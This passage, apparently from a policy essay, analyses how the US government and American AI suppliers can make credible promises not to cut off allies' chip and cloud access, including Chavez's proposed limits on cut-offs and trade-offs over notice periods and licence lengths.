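To keep such customers, American companies and officials now promise continued service. The best-known government promise is the "ironclad" one on chips for the United Arab Emirates. According to Chavez, it holds as long as the Emirates follows the agreed security terms, which include audits and are mostly meant to keep the chips from reaching anyone else. The promise is not a law, so a later administration could drop it. But the US government has made it publicly and repeatedly, and would damage its reputation by breaking it without a good reason. It is staking its reputation on not cutting off service, much as Schelling's union stakes its reputation on striking.

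Cloud companies offer "sovereign clouds", designed to be harder for a foreign government to interfere with. Amazon, for example, governs its European version separately from its other regions. Microsoft has pledged to challenge any order to suspend its European operations. Chavez thinks these measures can slow a cut-off, make it harder to hide and give customers grounds to contest it, but cannot prevent it.

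A supplier can make a firmer promise by giving up the ability to break it. In the 1990s the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite-navigation system, less accurate than the military one. It stopped in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to degrade the signal, so a president who wanted that ability back would need new satellites. The nearest equivalents in AI are open-weight models and chips without a lock. A supplier that provides either cannot later threaten to shut it off.

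Chavez proposes keeping the power and limiting it. For allies and trusted partners that meet their own security commitments, his rules would work like this:

- Washington could cut off a partner only for listed reasons, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, prohibited military use or stealing model weights.
- It would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, and say which legal power it was using. A faster procedure would cover narrowly defined emergencies.
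- It would try smaller steps before a full cut-off, such as slowing the service or supervising a handover.
- Hospitals and other essential public services would keep running even then.
- If the concern was a whole model and not a particular customer, officials would have to justify the breadth of the order and choose the narrowest one that worked.

He would test these terms in deals under the American AI Exports Program and later put them into law. The existing powers are in permanent statutes, whereas a new president can cancel an executive order on the first day, as President Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's main order on AI.

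The rules would have required officials to narrow the June order, or at least to explain why they could not. It is less clear whether the rules would have prevented the order, since officials described it as an emergency and someone would have to decide whether they were right. Chavez's proposal needs a court or joint panel that can decide this within days, because a ruling six months later would be of little use to a hospital.

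### One mechanism for adversaries and allies

An ally deciding whether to build on an American service cares mainly about p, the chance that it will lose the service even if it keeps to the terms. A high p also weakens the threat against an adversary, as the deterrence formula shows. Rules that make unjustified cut-offs rarer can therefore both reassure the ally and strengthen the threat, provided they don't make justified cut-offs much less likely to work.

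The two aims conflict over how much notice to give. A customer using a hosted model can spend 30 days' notice moving its data and saving some of the model's replies, but it still loses the model. A customer with encrypted weights gets another 30 days to attack the hardware and extract the key. If the issuer keeps renewing licences for 100,000 chips during those 30 days, the customer gets another 3 million chip-days of computing. A supplier can safely give generous notice only where the recipient has little to copy or stockpile.

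Smaller penalties can also help deter violations. Schelling observed that a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. Suppose an ally thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington would respond to a violation by cutting off all the ally's AI services, a loss of 100. The expected loss is 20, which is too little to deter a violation worth 30 to the ally. If the ally instead thinks there is a 90% chance of losing only the newest models, a loss of 40, the expected loss is 36, which is enough.

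An article in Chicago Policy Review predicts that different countries will get different versions of the same American AI system. Washington could then lower a country's level of access without disconnecting it. The article recommends telling allies in advance what decides their level, when they could lose it and what protects them from a sudden withdrawal. Without such rules, some allies would see a lower level as punishment and others would see it as ordinary trade pressure.

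Allies can also hold something the supplier needs, a rough equivalent of Williamson's hostages. The Netherlands has ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC, which manufactures most of them. The Gulf states have money and energy. If the American government cut off one of these partners, it would risk losing what that partner provides. Most countries have nothing comparable, and Washington has good reason to reproduce these industries at home.

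A supplier of licensed chips could use the same hardware everywhere and vary the length of the licence. Trusted allies might get a year at a time, and riskier customers 30 days. But an allied government can turn hostile faster than its licences run out. AerCap's Russian customers were ordinary airlines until February 2022. If an ally with 100,000 chips on staggered one-year licences turned hostile, it could still use about 18 million chip-days of computing before they all expired.
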